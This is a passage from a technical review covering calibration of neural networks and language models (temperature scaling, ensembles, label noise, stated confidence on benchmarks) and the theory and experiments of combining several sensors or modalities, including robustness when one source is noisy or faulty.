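| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | LeNet | 4.85 | 2.02 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | ResNet-110 | 4.60 | 0.83 | 1.5 |
| ImageNet | 25,000 | ResNet-152 | 5.48 | 1.86 | 1.0 |
| 20 News | 7,528 | averaging network | 8.02 | 4.11 | 1.8 |
| Reuters | 2,189 | averaging network | 0.85 | 0.91 | 3.3 |

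Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number T before the softmax. For example, logits of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. With T = 2, the logits become 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A T below 1 raises the highest probability, and a very large T makes all classes almost equally probable. The fitted T is the value that gives the lowest log loss on held-out cases. Because the division doesn't change the order of the logits, the network's answers and accuracy stay the same.

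Temperature scaling can do this much with one number only because the networks' overconfidence was similar across inputs. More flexible corrections can do worse. Matrix scaling, which mixes all the logits, fits 10,100 numbers when there are 100 classes. With only 5,000 held-out images for fitting, it raised the calibration error of the CIFAR-100 ResNet from 16.53 to 25.49 per cent.

The large improvements in the table are far greater than chance would produce. The remaining error on ImageNet is probably also real, and it may be larger than measured because errors can cancel within the 15 bins. On CIFAR-10, histogram binning reached 0.58 per cent and temperature scaling 0.83 per cent, but both values are too close to the noise to rank the methods. The change on Reuters cannot be interpreted either.

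Guo and colleagues found higher calibration errors in deeper and wider networks, in those with batch normalization (a rescaling of the signals between layers), and in those trained with little weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They do not claim that any of these causes miscalibration. In one training run on CIFAR-100, the test error fell from 29 to 27 per cent while the network's probabilities got worse, as measured by log loss on the test images.

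### When the data change

A temperature fitted on one kind of image may not suit another. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested this by distorting test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, each at five strengths. They also replaced random entries in a dataset of clicks on online advertisements. The table shows the median ECE, in per cent, across the altered versions of each dataset, with the upper quartile in brackets. The paper does not state the number of bins.

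| Dataset | Plain network | Temperature scaling | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12.7 (28.8) | 4.9 (18.0) | 3.7 (11.0) |
| ImageNet | 10.2 (16.4) | 7.2 (12.9) | 3.2 (5.3) |
| Advertisement clicks | 9.7 (13.5) | 11.3 (14.9) | 10.0 (14.1) |

The ensemble averages the probabilities of ten networks that started training from different random weights. Such networks tend to disagree on unfamiliar images, which lowers the averaged confidence, whereas the temperature stays at the value that suited the original images. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not help, so the ensemble's advantage does not come from size alone. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit.

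At the upper quartile, the ensemble did clearly better than temperature scaling on both image datasets, by 7 or more percentage points. Its advantage was smaller at the CIFAR-10 median (3.7 against 4.9 per cent), and at the lower quartile temperature scaling did better (2.2 against 3.1 per cent). On the advertisement data, the ensemble had no advantage in ECE over the plain network, and temperature scaling was slightly worse than no correction.

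### Later image architectures

Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) evaluated 180 image classifiers from 16 families in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Their main estimates use 100 equal-mass bins and 40,000 images, 80 per cent of the ImageNet validation set. Contrary to the 2017 trend, two recent families, the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, were both highly accurate and better calibrated than older networks. Neither relies on convolution, the sliding filters used in ResNets. Temperature scaling reduced the older networks' calibration errors but did not remove the difference between the families.

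Within most families, larger models had slightly higher calibration errors on ordinary images but were better calibrated on strongly distorted ones. The amount of training data made little difference to calibration. For one ResNet-type model pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images, the ECE after temperature scaling was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185. The chance limit for 100 bins and 40,000 images is 0.020, so a large part of each value may be noise, and the differences between them are not meaningful.

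The number of bins can reverse a conclusion about calibration. After temperature scaling, Minderer and colleagues found a nearly linear relation between ECE and classification error among models of this type, but whether the line rose or fell depended on the number of bins. Extra bins add the most noise for less accurate models, whose accuracy is closer to 50%. A claim that accurate models are worse calibrated therefore needs to hold for more than one number of bins.

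The comparison between model families depends less on the choice of metric. It held across several versions of the ECE, and for the Brier score and log loss after Minderer and colleagues removed the part that accuracy alone predicts. The same models usually still offered the best available combinations of accuracy and calibration.

Minderer and colleagues' results can be reconciled with those of Ovadia and colleagues, who found that good calibration on ordinary test data does not usually carry over to altered data. Minderer and colleagues compared different designs, while Ovadia and colleagues compared ways of obtaining probabilities from similar networks. A well-calibrated design can remain better calibrated than others on distorted images even if a temperature fitted to it no longer suits those images.

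Calibration also has to be weighed against accuracy. Minderer and colleagues compared two models, one with an error rate 8 percentage points lower and the other with an ECE 0.9 points lower. They assumed a fixed penalty for each abstention and a higher one for each mistake. The more accurate model had the lower total penalty at every abstention rate up to 70 per cent.

### Calibration and curvature during training

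*Too Sharp, Too Sure* (Morosini, Gjika and colleagues, 2026) studies how miscalibration arises during training. It tracks the ECE and sharpness of a small network trained on CIFAR-10. Sharpness measures how strongly the loss curves when the weights change in the most sensitive direction. On the training images, ECE and sharpness both rose early and fell later. Their correlation over time averaged between 0.63 and 0.92, depending on the optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights).

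On test images, the correlation was at least 0.96 for three optimizers but only 0.15 for AdamW and −0.10 for Muon. With Muon, the ECE on the training images fell almost to zero while the test ECE stayed high. Low sharpness therefore does not reliably indicate good calibration on new data.

Morosini and colleagues explain the link through the margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. For K classes, they prove that

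ECE ≤ (K − 1) × average of e^(−margin),

and that the same average, multiplied by a factor for how strongly the weights affect the scores, also limits the sharpness. Once the network classifies every training image correctly, its accuracy there is 100 per cent, and the ECE is just the average distance of its confidence from 1. Growing margins then shrink both quantities. But every misclassified image has a negative margin and adds more than 1 to the sum. With ten classes and 20 per cent errors, the limit is above 1.8, which rules out nothing because the ECE can't exceed 1.

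A training loss that keeps margins large when an image changes slightly lowered the ECE of a ResNet trained with Muon from 0.065 to 0.019 on the CIFAR-10 test set, using 15 bins. This is a clear improvement. With an optimizer that already favours low sharpness, the ECE fell from 0.020 to 0.017, which is too small a difference to interpret given the spread of 0.005 between runs. The experiments compared the loss with ordinary training but not with temperature scaling, which takes much less compute.

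A network with a low ECE still makes some confident mistakes, and its output alone does not distinguish them from correct answers. In *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration*, Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues (2025) compare each image with held-out images that have similar internal features to judge whether the network's answer is probably wrong, and lower the confidence if so. They report fewer confident mistakes on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than with isotonic regression, at a similar ECE.

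### Obtaining a confidence from a language model

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. For a multiple-choice question, the probability of the chosen letter can serve as the confidence. For a longer answer, one can multiply the probabilities of its tokens, but the product is the probability of one particular wording. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5 and "It is Paris" a probability of 0.4, the answer has a total probability of 0.9, which is higher than either number.

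Another method is to ask the model to give its confidence as a percentage along with its answer. This works with any system that returns text. However, the percentage is itself generated text, so it need not match the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens in its answer.

The third method is to ask the same question repeatedly and use the share of samples that give the most common answer as the confidence estimate. Different wordings of the same answer are counted together, but the method takes more compute and is imprecise. With 20 samples, the standard error of the share can be as high as 11 percentage points. A model that has learned a common misconception may also give the same wrong answer every time.

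The methods can give very different results when a model writes out its reasoning first. Suppose the reasoning leads to answer A in 60 per cent of samples and to B in the rest, and the model then writes the answer it reached with a token probability of 0.99. The agreement between samples is only 0.60, and the percentage the model states may match neither figure. A calibration result from one method therefore does not apply to the others.

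### Results for current language models

Most recent evaluations use confidence that models state as a percentage. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a test of expert-level academic questions, has models state their confidence from 0 to 100 per cent and reports the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, a version of the binned ECE that uses squared gaps. For the same bins, this error is at least as large as the version that uses absolute gaps, so it cannot be compared directly with the ECE values above. Every model in the original evaluation was poorly calibrated, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports errors above 70 per cent for most models in September 2025.

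Chance cannot plausibly explain gaps this large, because even with 100 questions in a bin, the standard error of the accuracy is at most 5 percentage points.

Comparisons between older and newer models are harder to interpret, because higher accuracy leaves less room for overconfidence. Average confidence can exceed accuracy by up to 90 points in a model that is right 10 per cent of the time, but by at most 60 in one that is right 40 per cent of the time. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a check and revision of the exam's questions, reports that Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of 40.4 per cent on the original version and a calibration error of 56, compared with the 59.6 it would have had if it had stated 100 per cent confidence in every answer. The decrease from the values above 70 from 2025 therefore does not show that the model's stated confidence had become more cautious.

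Calibration error does not measure how often a model makes false statements. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that a model that is always wrong and always states a confidence of 0 has a calibration error of 0. A model that is always right but always states a confidence of 0 has the largest possible error.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (September 2026), a later audit of newer models, asked models from six laboratories to state their confidence in their answers from 0 to 100. They routinely stated 90 to 100 but were right far less often. GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence in this range, so its percentages give a user little help in choosing which answers to check. Claude Fable 5 used more of the scale.

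A wider spread is useful only if the answers with lower confidence are wrong more often, and the samples are too small to measure this precisely. In the condition with buried evidence, 118 of Fable 5's answers had a usable percentage. If 30 of them fall in one confidence range and the true accuracy in that range is 80 per cent, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 7 percentage points. The audit also had to leave out 14 wrong answers that had no percentage, nine of them from Google's model.

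*ConfidenceBench* (July 2026) scored fifteen models and one human tester with the Brier score. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate, at 82.7 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.6 had a Brier score of 0.103. The human tester was right 70.5 per cent of the time and had a Brier score of 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing among four options and stating 25 per cent confidence.

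The benchmark paper describes Claude Opus 4.6 as the best-calibrated model, but its low Brier score may partly reflect a better separation of right from wrong answers. A perfectly calibrated model that is right 82.7 per cent of the time and always gives 82.7 per cent as its confidence would have a Brier score of 0.143. The difference of 0.002 between Claude Opus 4.6 and a single human tester is too small to rank one above the other.

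Models were also underconfident on questions designed to be unknowable. Their stated confidence was often 25 per cent, but they were right far more often than that. A model's calibration on one type of question may therefore be a poor guide to its calibration on another.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Reinforcement learning can be expected to affect calibration because it follows training that favors calibrated probabilities. Language models first learn to predict text with the log loss, a proper score, so if answer A is right with probability 0.6 and B with 0.4, the model minimizes its expected loss by giving A a probability of 0.6.

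Reinforcement learning can instead reward each right answer with 1 and each wrong one with 0. If the model gives A with probability q, the expected reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q,

which is highest at q = 1. The ideal model under this reward always answers A, so both its token probability and its agreement approach 1 although it is right only 60 per cent of the time. The reward does not depend on a stated percentage at all, so it gives the model no reason to state 60. Subtracting the Brier score of the stated percentage from the reward would change this, because the best percentage for answer A would then be 60.

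This calculation describes an incentive, but real training may stop far from the optimum. The evaluations above do not measure how large the effect is, because they compare finished models that also differ in size, data and other training. Isolating the effect would require testing the same model before and after reinforcement learning, with the same questions and the same method of obtaining confidence.

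Longer reasoning can also lower calibration error without making a model better at recognizing its mistakes, because the error falls if accuracy rises while stated confidence stays near 100 per cent. The reasoning models in the original evaluation on *Humanity's Last Exam* were also poorly calibrated, so reasoning alone did not ensure good calibration.

### Wrong labels in the test set

All these measurements treat the test labels as correct. Suppose 5 per cent of the labels in a two-class test are wrong, whatever the true class. Where an event truly happens in 95 per cent of cases, the labels show it in

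0.05 + 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.905,

or 90.5 per cent. Where it happens in 5 per cent, they show 9.5 per cent. A perfectly calibrated model then looks overconfident at both ends of the scale, while an underconfident model can look calibrated. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* shows that more test cases do not generally remove this bias, and neither does a majority vote among several annotators.

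With many classes, a wrong label rarely matches the model's answer, so most label errors make a correct answer count as a mistake. If 3 per cent of labels are wrong, a calibrated model with a confidence of 0.97 has a measured accuracy of about 0.94. This gap of 3 percentage points is larger than the ECE of 1.86 per cent that remained for the ImageNet network after temperature scaling. Small differences in measured calibration between well-calibrated models may therefore come from label errors, even on a very large test set.

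On the questions that *HLE-Verified* revised in *Humanity's Last Exam*, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 19.0 to 48.9 per cent and its calibration error fell from 74 to 45. On the full set, accuracy rose by 7.8 points and the error fell by 7. In both cases the error fell by almost as much as accuracy rose, as one would expect if the model's stated confidence hardly changed. Where a revision altered the question as well as the reference answer, part of the change comes from the model answering a different question. The error on the full set was still 49 after the revision, so faulty questions explain only a small part of the overconfidence.

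If the rates of labelling errors are known, the bias can be removed. Let a be the chance that an annotator labels a negative case as positive, and b the chance that a positive case gets the right label. Replacing each label A, coded as 0 or 1, with

(A − a)/(b − a)

gives the correct average. In the two-class example, a label of 1 becomes 1.056 and a label of 0 becomes −0.056. When the rates are unknown, *Noisy-Label Calibration* estimates them from how often several annotators agree. This requires that their errors be independent and equally common at every predicted probability within a true class. Both assumptions can fail on images that are hard for people and the model alike.

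Recalibrating a model on wrong labels can make its calibration worse. In a test on income data with simulated annotators, temperature scaling on the averaged labels raised the ECE against the original labels from 6.6 to 12.2 per cent, while the corrected version lowered it to 3.0 per cent. On medical survey data, however, the corrected version raised the ECE from 10.7 to 12.1 per cent.

The same problem appeared with real human labels for CIFAR-10 images, sorted into animals and vehicles. Recalibrating on the average of three people's labels lowered the ECE measured against those labels from 2.8 to 0.45 per cent, but worsened calibration measured against the dataset's original labels.

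## How combining several sensors reduces error

If two thermometers hang in the same room, the average of their readings usually has a smaller error than a single reading, because independent errors partly cancel. The gain depends on how noisy each thermometer is and how strongly their errors are correlated. If one thermometer is broken, the average can be less accurate than the working thermometer alone.

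### The best weighted average

Let x₁ and x₂ be two unbiased measurements of the same quantity, with independent errors and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. An average that gives weight w to the first and 1 − w to the second is also unbiased, so the best w is the one that gives the lowest variance. The variance is

w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂²,

and it is lowest where its slope, 2wσ₁² − 2(1 − w)σ₂², equals zero. This gives

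w = σ₂²/(σ₁² + σ₂²) = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²).

Each weight is therefore proportional to the inverse of that measurement's variance. Ernst (2006), in *A Bayesian view on multimodal cue integration*, calls this inverse the reliability. The reliability of the best average is the sum of the measurements' reliabilities.

Suppose the standard deviations are 1 and 2. The variances are 1 and 4, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the fused variance is 0.8. Equal weights would give a variance of 1.25, which is worse than using the first sensor alone. The weights need not be exact, since any weight between 0 and 0.4 on the second sensor gives a lower variance than the first sensor alone.

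### When the errors go together

Two cameras in the same fog tend to make similar mistakes. If the errors have correlation ρ, the variance gains a term, 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂, and the best weight for the first sensor becomes

w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

For the sensors with standard deviations of 1 and 2, this gives:

| Correlation | Best weights | Variance with the best weights | Variance with weights 0.8 and 0.2 |
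|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.875 and 0.125 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 1 and 0 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 0.8 | 1.33 and −0.33 | 0.80 | 1.31 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second sensor adds nothing, because its error behaves like the first sensor's error plus independent noise. This is an exception to Ernst's statement that combining correlated estimates still gives a more reliable result than each estimate alone. The exception occurs only when the correlation equals the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger.

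At a correlation of 0.8, the second sensor becomes useful again because it exaggerates the first sensor's errors. The difference between the readings then shows which way the first one is wrong, and the best weighted average subtracts part of the second reading. This requires a good estimate of the correlation. If the true correlation is 0.5, the weights chosen for 0.8 give a variance of 1.33.

A designer who wrongly assumes independence would keep the weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and expect a variance of 0.8. At a correlation of 0.5 the true variance is 1.12, so the system is overconfident and the fused result is less accurate than the first sensor alone. Adding more sensors of the same type does not solve this, because the average of n equally good sensors with variance σ² and correlation ρ has a variance of σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n), which never falls below ρσ².

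### What averaging does to a fault

Suppose the errors are independent again, but the second sensor develops a constant offset b. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the average shifts by 0.2b, so averaging reduces the effect of the fault but does not remove it. An offset of 10 shifts the result by 2, more than twice its normal standard deviation of 0.89.

The mean squared error is now 0.8 + 0.04b², compared with 1 for the first sensor alone, so fusion stops helping when b reaches √5, or about 2.24. The difference between the two readings normally has this same standard deviation, so one pair of readings is not enough to detect a fault of this size reliably. Averaging 100 differences over a long record reduces the standard deviation to 0.22, which is small enough to detect the fault reliably.

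The formula for the fused variance does not include the readings, so the system would report a variance of 0.8 whether its sensors agreed perfectly or differed by 10. Fusion can also discard the evidence of a conflict. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, readings of 9 and 14 give an average of 10, the same as readings of 10 and 10. A later stage that receives only the average cannot distinguish the two cases.

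### How people combine sight and touch

In 2002, Marc Ernst and Martin Banks tested whether people follow the inverse-variance rule. Four people judged the height of a virtual ridge about 55 mm high. They saw it as a three-dimensional pattern of dots, felt it between finger and thumb through force-feedback devices, or did both. Ernst and Banks shifted the dots randomly in depth to make sight less reliable.

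In one experiment, people first compared the heights of ridges by sight alone and by touch alone. How well they could distinguish two heights determined the variance of each sense, and these variances predicted the weight each sense would receive when the two were combined, without any adjustable parameter. People then saw and felt a ridge at the same time, but in some trials its visible height differed from its felt height by 3 or 6 mm. The height they perceived showed how much weight each sense received.

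According to Ernst, the predicted weight for sight was 0.78 without noise and 0.75, 0.48 and 0.16 at three increasing levels of noise. The perceived heights matched these predictions well, shifting from the seen height towards the felt height as the noise increased.

Someone who relied on sight in 78 per cent of trials and on touch in the rest would produce the same mean as someone who averaged the two, so matching weights alone don't show that people average. But averaging, unlike switching between the senses, can make judgements more precise than the better sense alone. When people used both senses, they distinguished heights about as precisely as the averaging rule predicted, which is strong evidence against switching.

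The experiment tested only four people, and none of them noticed the conflicts, which never exceeded 11 per cent of the height. It therefore shows how people deal with ordinary noise, but not what they do when one sense is badly wrong.

### Deciding whether two signals belong together

Averaging two signals makes sense only if they come from the same source. A hunter who hears a bird and sees a branch move should combine the sound and the movement if the bird moved the branch, but not if the wind did. *Distilling noise characteristics and prior expectations in multisensory causal inference* explains this with a similar example.

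Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, proposed that people first estimate the probability P that a sight and a sound have a common cause. Their best estimate of the sound's position is then

P × (estimate from both signals) + (1 − P) × (estimate from the sound alone).

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flash and a sound share a cause. This probability depends on how often sights and sounds share a cause in general, and on whether sensory noise could plausibly explain the distance between the flash and the sound. As the distance grows, the probability falls, and the flash has less influence on the perceived position of the sound.

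To test this, Körding and colleagues presented brief flashes and bursts of noise to 19 people. Each flash and each sound came from one of five positions between 10° left and 10° right of centre, chosen independently, and people reported where they saw the flash and heard the sound. The model has four parameters: the noise in vision, the noise in hearing, a tendency to expect things near the centre, and the prior probability of a common cause. It explained 97 per cent of the variance in 250 response frequencies. When the researchers fitted the model to half the data and tested it on the other half, it still explained 96 per cent.

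A model that always fuses the signals did much worse. The fitted standard deviations were 2.1° for sight and 9.2° for hearing, so the inverse-variance rule would give sight about 95 per cent of the weight and place nearly every sound at the flash, but people did not hear the sounds there. The always-fusing model also fitted the data far worse than a model that never fuses the signals, which is less surprising given that the flash and the sound came from different positions in 20 of the 25 combinations.

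The fitted prior probability of a common cause was 0.28. With the average parameter values, a flash and a sound that both seem to come from straight ahead have a 39 per cent chance of sharing a cause. This falls to 14 per cent if the sound seems to come from 20° to the side. Körding and colleagues also applied the model to an earlier experiment that asked people directly whether the two signals had one cause, and the model explained 72 per cent of the variance in their answers. Later behavioural work supports the general pattern. *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration*, a 2026 review, describes a gradual change from integration to separation as the distance between the signals grows, which forced fusion cannot explain.

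The same calculation can protect a machine against a faulty sensor, because a broken sensor's reading, like a sound from an unrelated source, says little about the quantity of interest. Return to the sensors with standard deviations of 1 and 2. Suppose the second one works 95 per cent of the time, and when it fails, the difference between the readings has a standard deviation of 20. The system then weights the second reading by 0.2 times the probability that this sensor is working:

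| Difference between the readings | Probability that the second sensor works | Shift with plain averaging | Shift after this check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 1.0 | 0.94 |
| 7 | 0.57 | 1.4 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 2.0 | 0.02 |

The check almost entirely removes the largest fault but lets moderate ones through. It also relies on knowing which sensor is likely to fail. If both are equally prone to faults, a difference of 10 between their readings shows that something is wrong but not which reading to discard. A third sensor can identify the faulty reading, as can knowledge of the conditions, such as darkness for a camera.

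### Information that a second source can replace

So far, both sensors have measured the same quantity. Ernst points out that the senses more often provide complementary information, as when a person sees an object's colour and feels its weight. No weighting rule can recover the colour from touch, because touch doesn't measure colour.

A simulation by Huang, Du and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Multi-modal Learning Better than Single (Provably)*, shows how much a missing source costs. They generated four sources of 100 random numbers each and trained networks to predict the sum of all 400 numbers. In some versions, the other three sources partly or completely copied the first. The table gives the mean squared error:

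| Sources available | No overlap | Half overlap | Complete overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 301.9 | 75.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 207.5 | 51.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 103.2 | 26.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without overlap between the sources, each missing source adds about 100 to the error. With half overlap it adds about 25, and with complete overlap it adds nothing. Huang and colleagues trained a separate network for each set of sources, so these errors show how accurate a network can be when it is trained only on the remaining sources. They don't measure how much worse a network trained on all four would perform if it lost one.

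When a sensor fails, the error can depend heavily on how the network divided its weights between the sensors. Suppose the target is a + b + 3c, where only the camera provides a, only the lidar provides b, and both provide c. The three parts are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. If the camera fails and its input becomes zero, an error variance of 1 is unavoidable because a is lost. A network that took c entirely from the camera loses c as well, so its error variance is 1 + 9 = 10. A network that took half of c from each sensor has an error variance of 1 + 1.5² = 3.25. Both networks are perfect on clean data, so training on clean data does not favor the safer one. To reach the minimum of 1 whichever sensor fails, a network would have to change its weights when the failure occurs.

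Some information is available only when sources are combined. For example, judging whether a speaker's lips match the soundtrack requires both the picture and the sound. In such tasks, the second modality cannot compensate when the first one fails.

### Why an extra input can make a trained network worse

Another input never makes an ideal predictor worse, because the predictor can ignore any input that doesn't help. Kim and Ghosh state this as an inequality: the mutual information between the target and all the sources together is at least as large as that between the target and any one source. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

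A real network has to learn from limited data what to ignore. In their 2021 paper, Huang and colleagues analysed networks that turn the inputs into a common internal representation and predict from that. Their theory favours adding modalities if

drop in training loss ≥ √(C_more/m) − √(C_fewer/m),

where m is the number of training cases, and C measures how flexible the network is with more or with fewer modalities. A more flexible network can fit chance patterns more easily, but this disadvantage shrinks as m grows.

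The result assumes that the network can represent the true relation and that training finds the best fit to the data. Even then, the general theorems only limit how much worse a larger set of modalities can be than a smaller one. The paper proves that the larger set's representation is at least as good only in a special linear case, and it leaves the general question open.

In an experiment with recordings of acted emotions, accuracy with 13,200 training examples rose from 49.9 per cent with text alone to 53.9 per cent with text, audio and video. With about 13 examples, the three modalities together reached 32.2 per cent, while one pair reached 38.4 per cent. According to the paper's text, three modalities did worse than one in small samples, but its table shows them slightly ahead of text alone at every sample size, so there is evidence of a loss only in comparison with pairs.

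Adding inputs can reduce accuracy on large datasets too. Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019), in *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, trained networks to recognize human actions in Kinetics, a collection of about 260,000 videos. The network that used only the images classified 72.6 per cent of validation videos correctly. Adding sound lowered this to 71.4 per cent, and adding both sound and optical flow, a record of how the image moves, lowered it to 70.0 per cent. In principle, the larger network could match the smaller one if the weights for the extra inputs were zero, but training did not produce that solution.

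The joint network of images and sound was more accurate on its training data but less accurate on new videos, so it was overfitting. The sound network overfitted the most and the image network the least, so no single training schedule suited both. Wang and colleagues therefore gave each modality its own classifier and loss, alongside the joint one. They weighted each loss in proportion to G/O², where G is the improvement on held-out data over a trial period and O is the growth of the gap between training and held-out loss. This resembles inverse-variance weighting, with overfitting in place of noise. Accuracy rose to 75.8 per cent, so the sound contained useful information that ordinary joint training had not used.

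### Competition between modalities

Overfitting is only part of the explanation. In joint training, all the encoders learn from the error of one combined prediction. If the lidar's features alone already give the right class a probability of 0.95, the camera's encoder has an error signal of only 0.05 to learn from. Trained alone, the camera's encoder might still give that class a probability of 0.5, and its error signal would be ten times as strong.

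Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Modality Competition*, proved that joint training can stop an encoder from learning. A simplified network trained jointly on two modalities learns only some of the modalities well, and the random starting weights influence which ones. They also trained a network to classify items from pictures and text, then tested its image encoder. For some classes, the encoder's accuracy was zero, although a network trained only on images had recognized some of those items. *Characterizing and overcoming the greedy nature of learning* (2022) found in several tasks and network designs that many jointly trained models relied on one modality and largely ignored the other.

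With real sensors, the outcome is probably less random than in the proof. *SiMO* (2026) reports that a jointly trained camera and lidar model did worse than the best model trained on lidar alone. It attributes this to the lidar branch learning faster and then dominating, because lidar gives three-dimensional positions directly, while a camera's network has to infer them from flat images.

Competition between modalities during joint training affects the information they share, which could protect against a fault in one of them. *Multimodal Classification via Total Correlation Maximization* (2026) points out that once the network has learned about the class from the sound, the visual encoder only needs to learn what the sound lacks. The network may then take shared information from only one source. Training the encoders separately avoids this, and *On Uni-Modal Feature Learning in Supervised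 Multi-Modal Learning* (2023) proves in a simplified setting that an ensemble of separately trained encoders can do better than joint training. However, such encoders cannot learn relations between the modalities, such as whether lip movements match the sound.

*A Theory of Multimodal Learning* (2023) proves that using several modalities has an advantage over using one when the modalities are related but provide different information. The advantage is mainly that less data is needed. According to the paper, a single modality is hard to beat when data are plentiful.

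Newer training methods try to balance the encoders, for example by slowing the one that learns faster. In the comparisons in *AIM* (2025), every balancing method beat plain joint training on every dataset. The paper's own method raised accuracy by 13.85 per cent on CREMA-D, a set of acted emotional speech, and by 7.36 per cent on Kinetics-Sounds. *Balance-aware Sequence Sampling Makes Multi-modal Learning Better* (2025) also reports improvements from most balancing methods, and finds that text alone beats most plain fusion methods on a set of Twitter posts. Both papers introduce their own methods, so independent tests would be stronger evidence. Balancing may also solve only part of the problem. *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026) attributes the dominance of one modality to training all the encoders on a shared objective. It cites a theoretical result that joint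 training can create a lasting bias towards one modality, which changing the strength of each encoder's updates cannot fully correct.

A model that learns to understand images, generate images and process text with one set of weights must divide its limited capacity among these tasks. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) found that simple tasks in one modality help the other, while complex tasks compete for capacity and hurt it overall. Sharing the layers that relate different parts of the input helped, as did giving each modality its own feed-forward layers, which process each part separately.

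*Strong Fused Performance Can Mask Branch Collapse in a Dual-View Heart-Sound Classifier* (2026) warns that a fused model can perform well even when one of its branches has collapsed, so published gains from fusion do not prove that both branches contribute. Whether such collapse also occurs when the encoders were pretrained on unlabelled data was still untested.

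## What happens when one source is noisy, missing or attacked

To test how well a fused model works when one source fails, testers damage that source, leave the others intact and measure the model's accuracy again. Interpreting the result takes two comparisons. Comparing it with the accuracy of a model that uses only the damaged source shows how much the other sources help, while comparing it with that of a model that uses only the intact sources shows whether including the damaged source now lowers accuracy. Most of the experiments below include at most one of these comparisons.

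### Noise in a linear model

Kim and Ghosh calculate the effect of noise in a linear model with two sources. Each source contains one quantity of its own, and both contain a shared quantity. For example, let the target be

1 × (what only source 1 contains) + 3 × (what only source 2 contains) + 4 × (what both contain).

The model can read the shared quantity from either source, with weights g₁ and g₂. As long as g₁ + g₂ = 4, it makes no errors on clean data. Now add independent noise with variance 1 to every number that comes from one source. The model multiplies this noise by its weights for that source, so the mean squared error is 1² + g₁² if source 1 is noisy and 3² + g₂² if source 2 is noisy:

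| Shared weight on sources 1 and 2 | Error if source 1 is noisy | Error if source 2 is noisy | Worst single source | Error if both are noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 4 | 1 | 25 | 25 | 26 |
| 2 and 2 | 5 | 13 | 13 | 18 |
| 3 and 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 4 and 0 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 26 |

The standard least-squares solution splits the shared weight evenly. This is also the best choice if both sources are noisy at once, but its worst error when only one source is noisy is 13. Using a weight of 3 for source 1 and 1 for source 2 reduces this to 10. Source 2 gets the smaller weight because its noise already causes more error through the quantity that only source 2 contains.

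In general, if the coefficients are a and b for the separate quantities and c for the shared one, the best weight on source 1 is

g₁ = (c/2) × (1 + (b² − a²)/c²),

which gives 2 × (1 + 8/16) = 3 here. If b² is larger than a² + c², the formula gives more than the whole shared weight, and the best choice is then to read the shared quantity from source 1 alone. With b = 5, for example, the worst error is 25, and no division of the shared weight can lower it.

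All four rows fit clean data perfectly, so training on clean data does not favour the safer ones, as in the earlier camera and lidar example.

### Training against the worst single source

Kim and Ghosh therefore propose a different training objective, the maximum single-source noise loss. For sources x₁ to x_n with noise ε₁ to ε_n, it is

largest value, over all sources i, of loss(y, f(x₁, …, x_i + ε_i, …, x_n)).

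Only one source is noisy in each term, and the objective keeps the term with the largest loss. In the linear example, minimizing it gives the weights 3 and 1. In a deep network, nobody knows in advance which weights carry shared information, so the training has to find them from damaged examples:

1. Make one copy of a batch of examples for each source, and add noise to only that source.
2. Compute the loss on every copy, and update the network using the copy with the largest loss.
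3. Update the network on a clean batch, so that it stays accurate on clean data.
4. Repeat.

A cheaper version skips the comparison in step 2 and damages the sources in turn.

Kim and Ghosh also changed the fusion layer of AVOD, a detector that locates cars in three dimensions from camera images and lidar. AVOD averages the two feature maps channel by channel, so the fifth camera channel is averaged with the fifth lidar channel even though the two may represent different things. The new layer learns which channels to mix, and a penalty pushes most of the mixing weights towards zero.

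They trained the detectors on 3,712 road scenes from the KITTI dataset and tested them on 3,769 others. The noise was heavy. On the camera image, its standard deviation was three-quarters of the full brightness range. The table gives the average precision for scenes of moderate difficulty. This score runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the cars with fewer false alarms.

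| Fusion layer | Training | Clean data | One noisy source (the worse of the two) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | clean data only | 72.7 | 41.8 |
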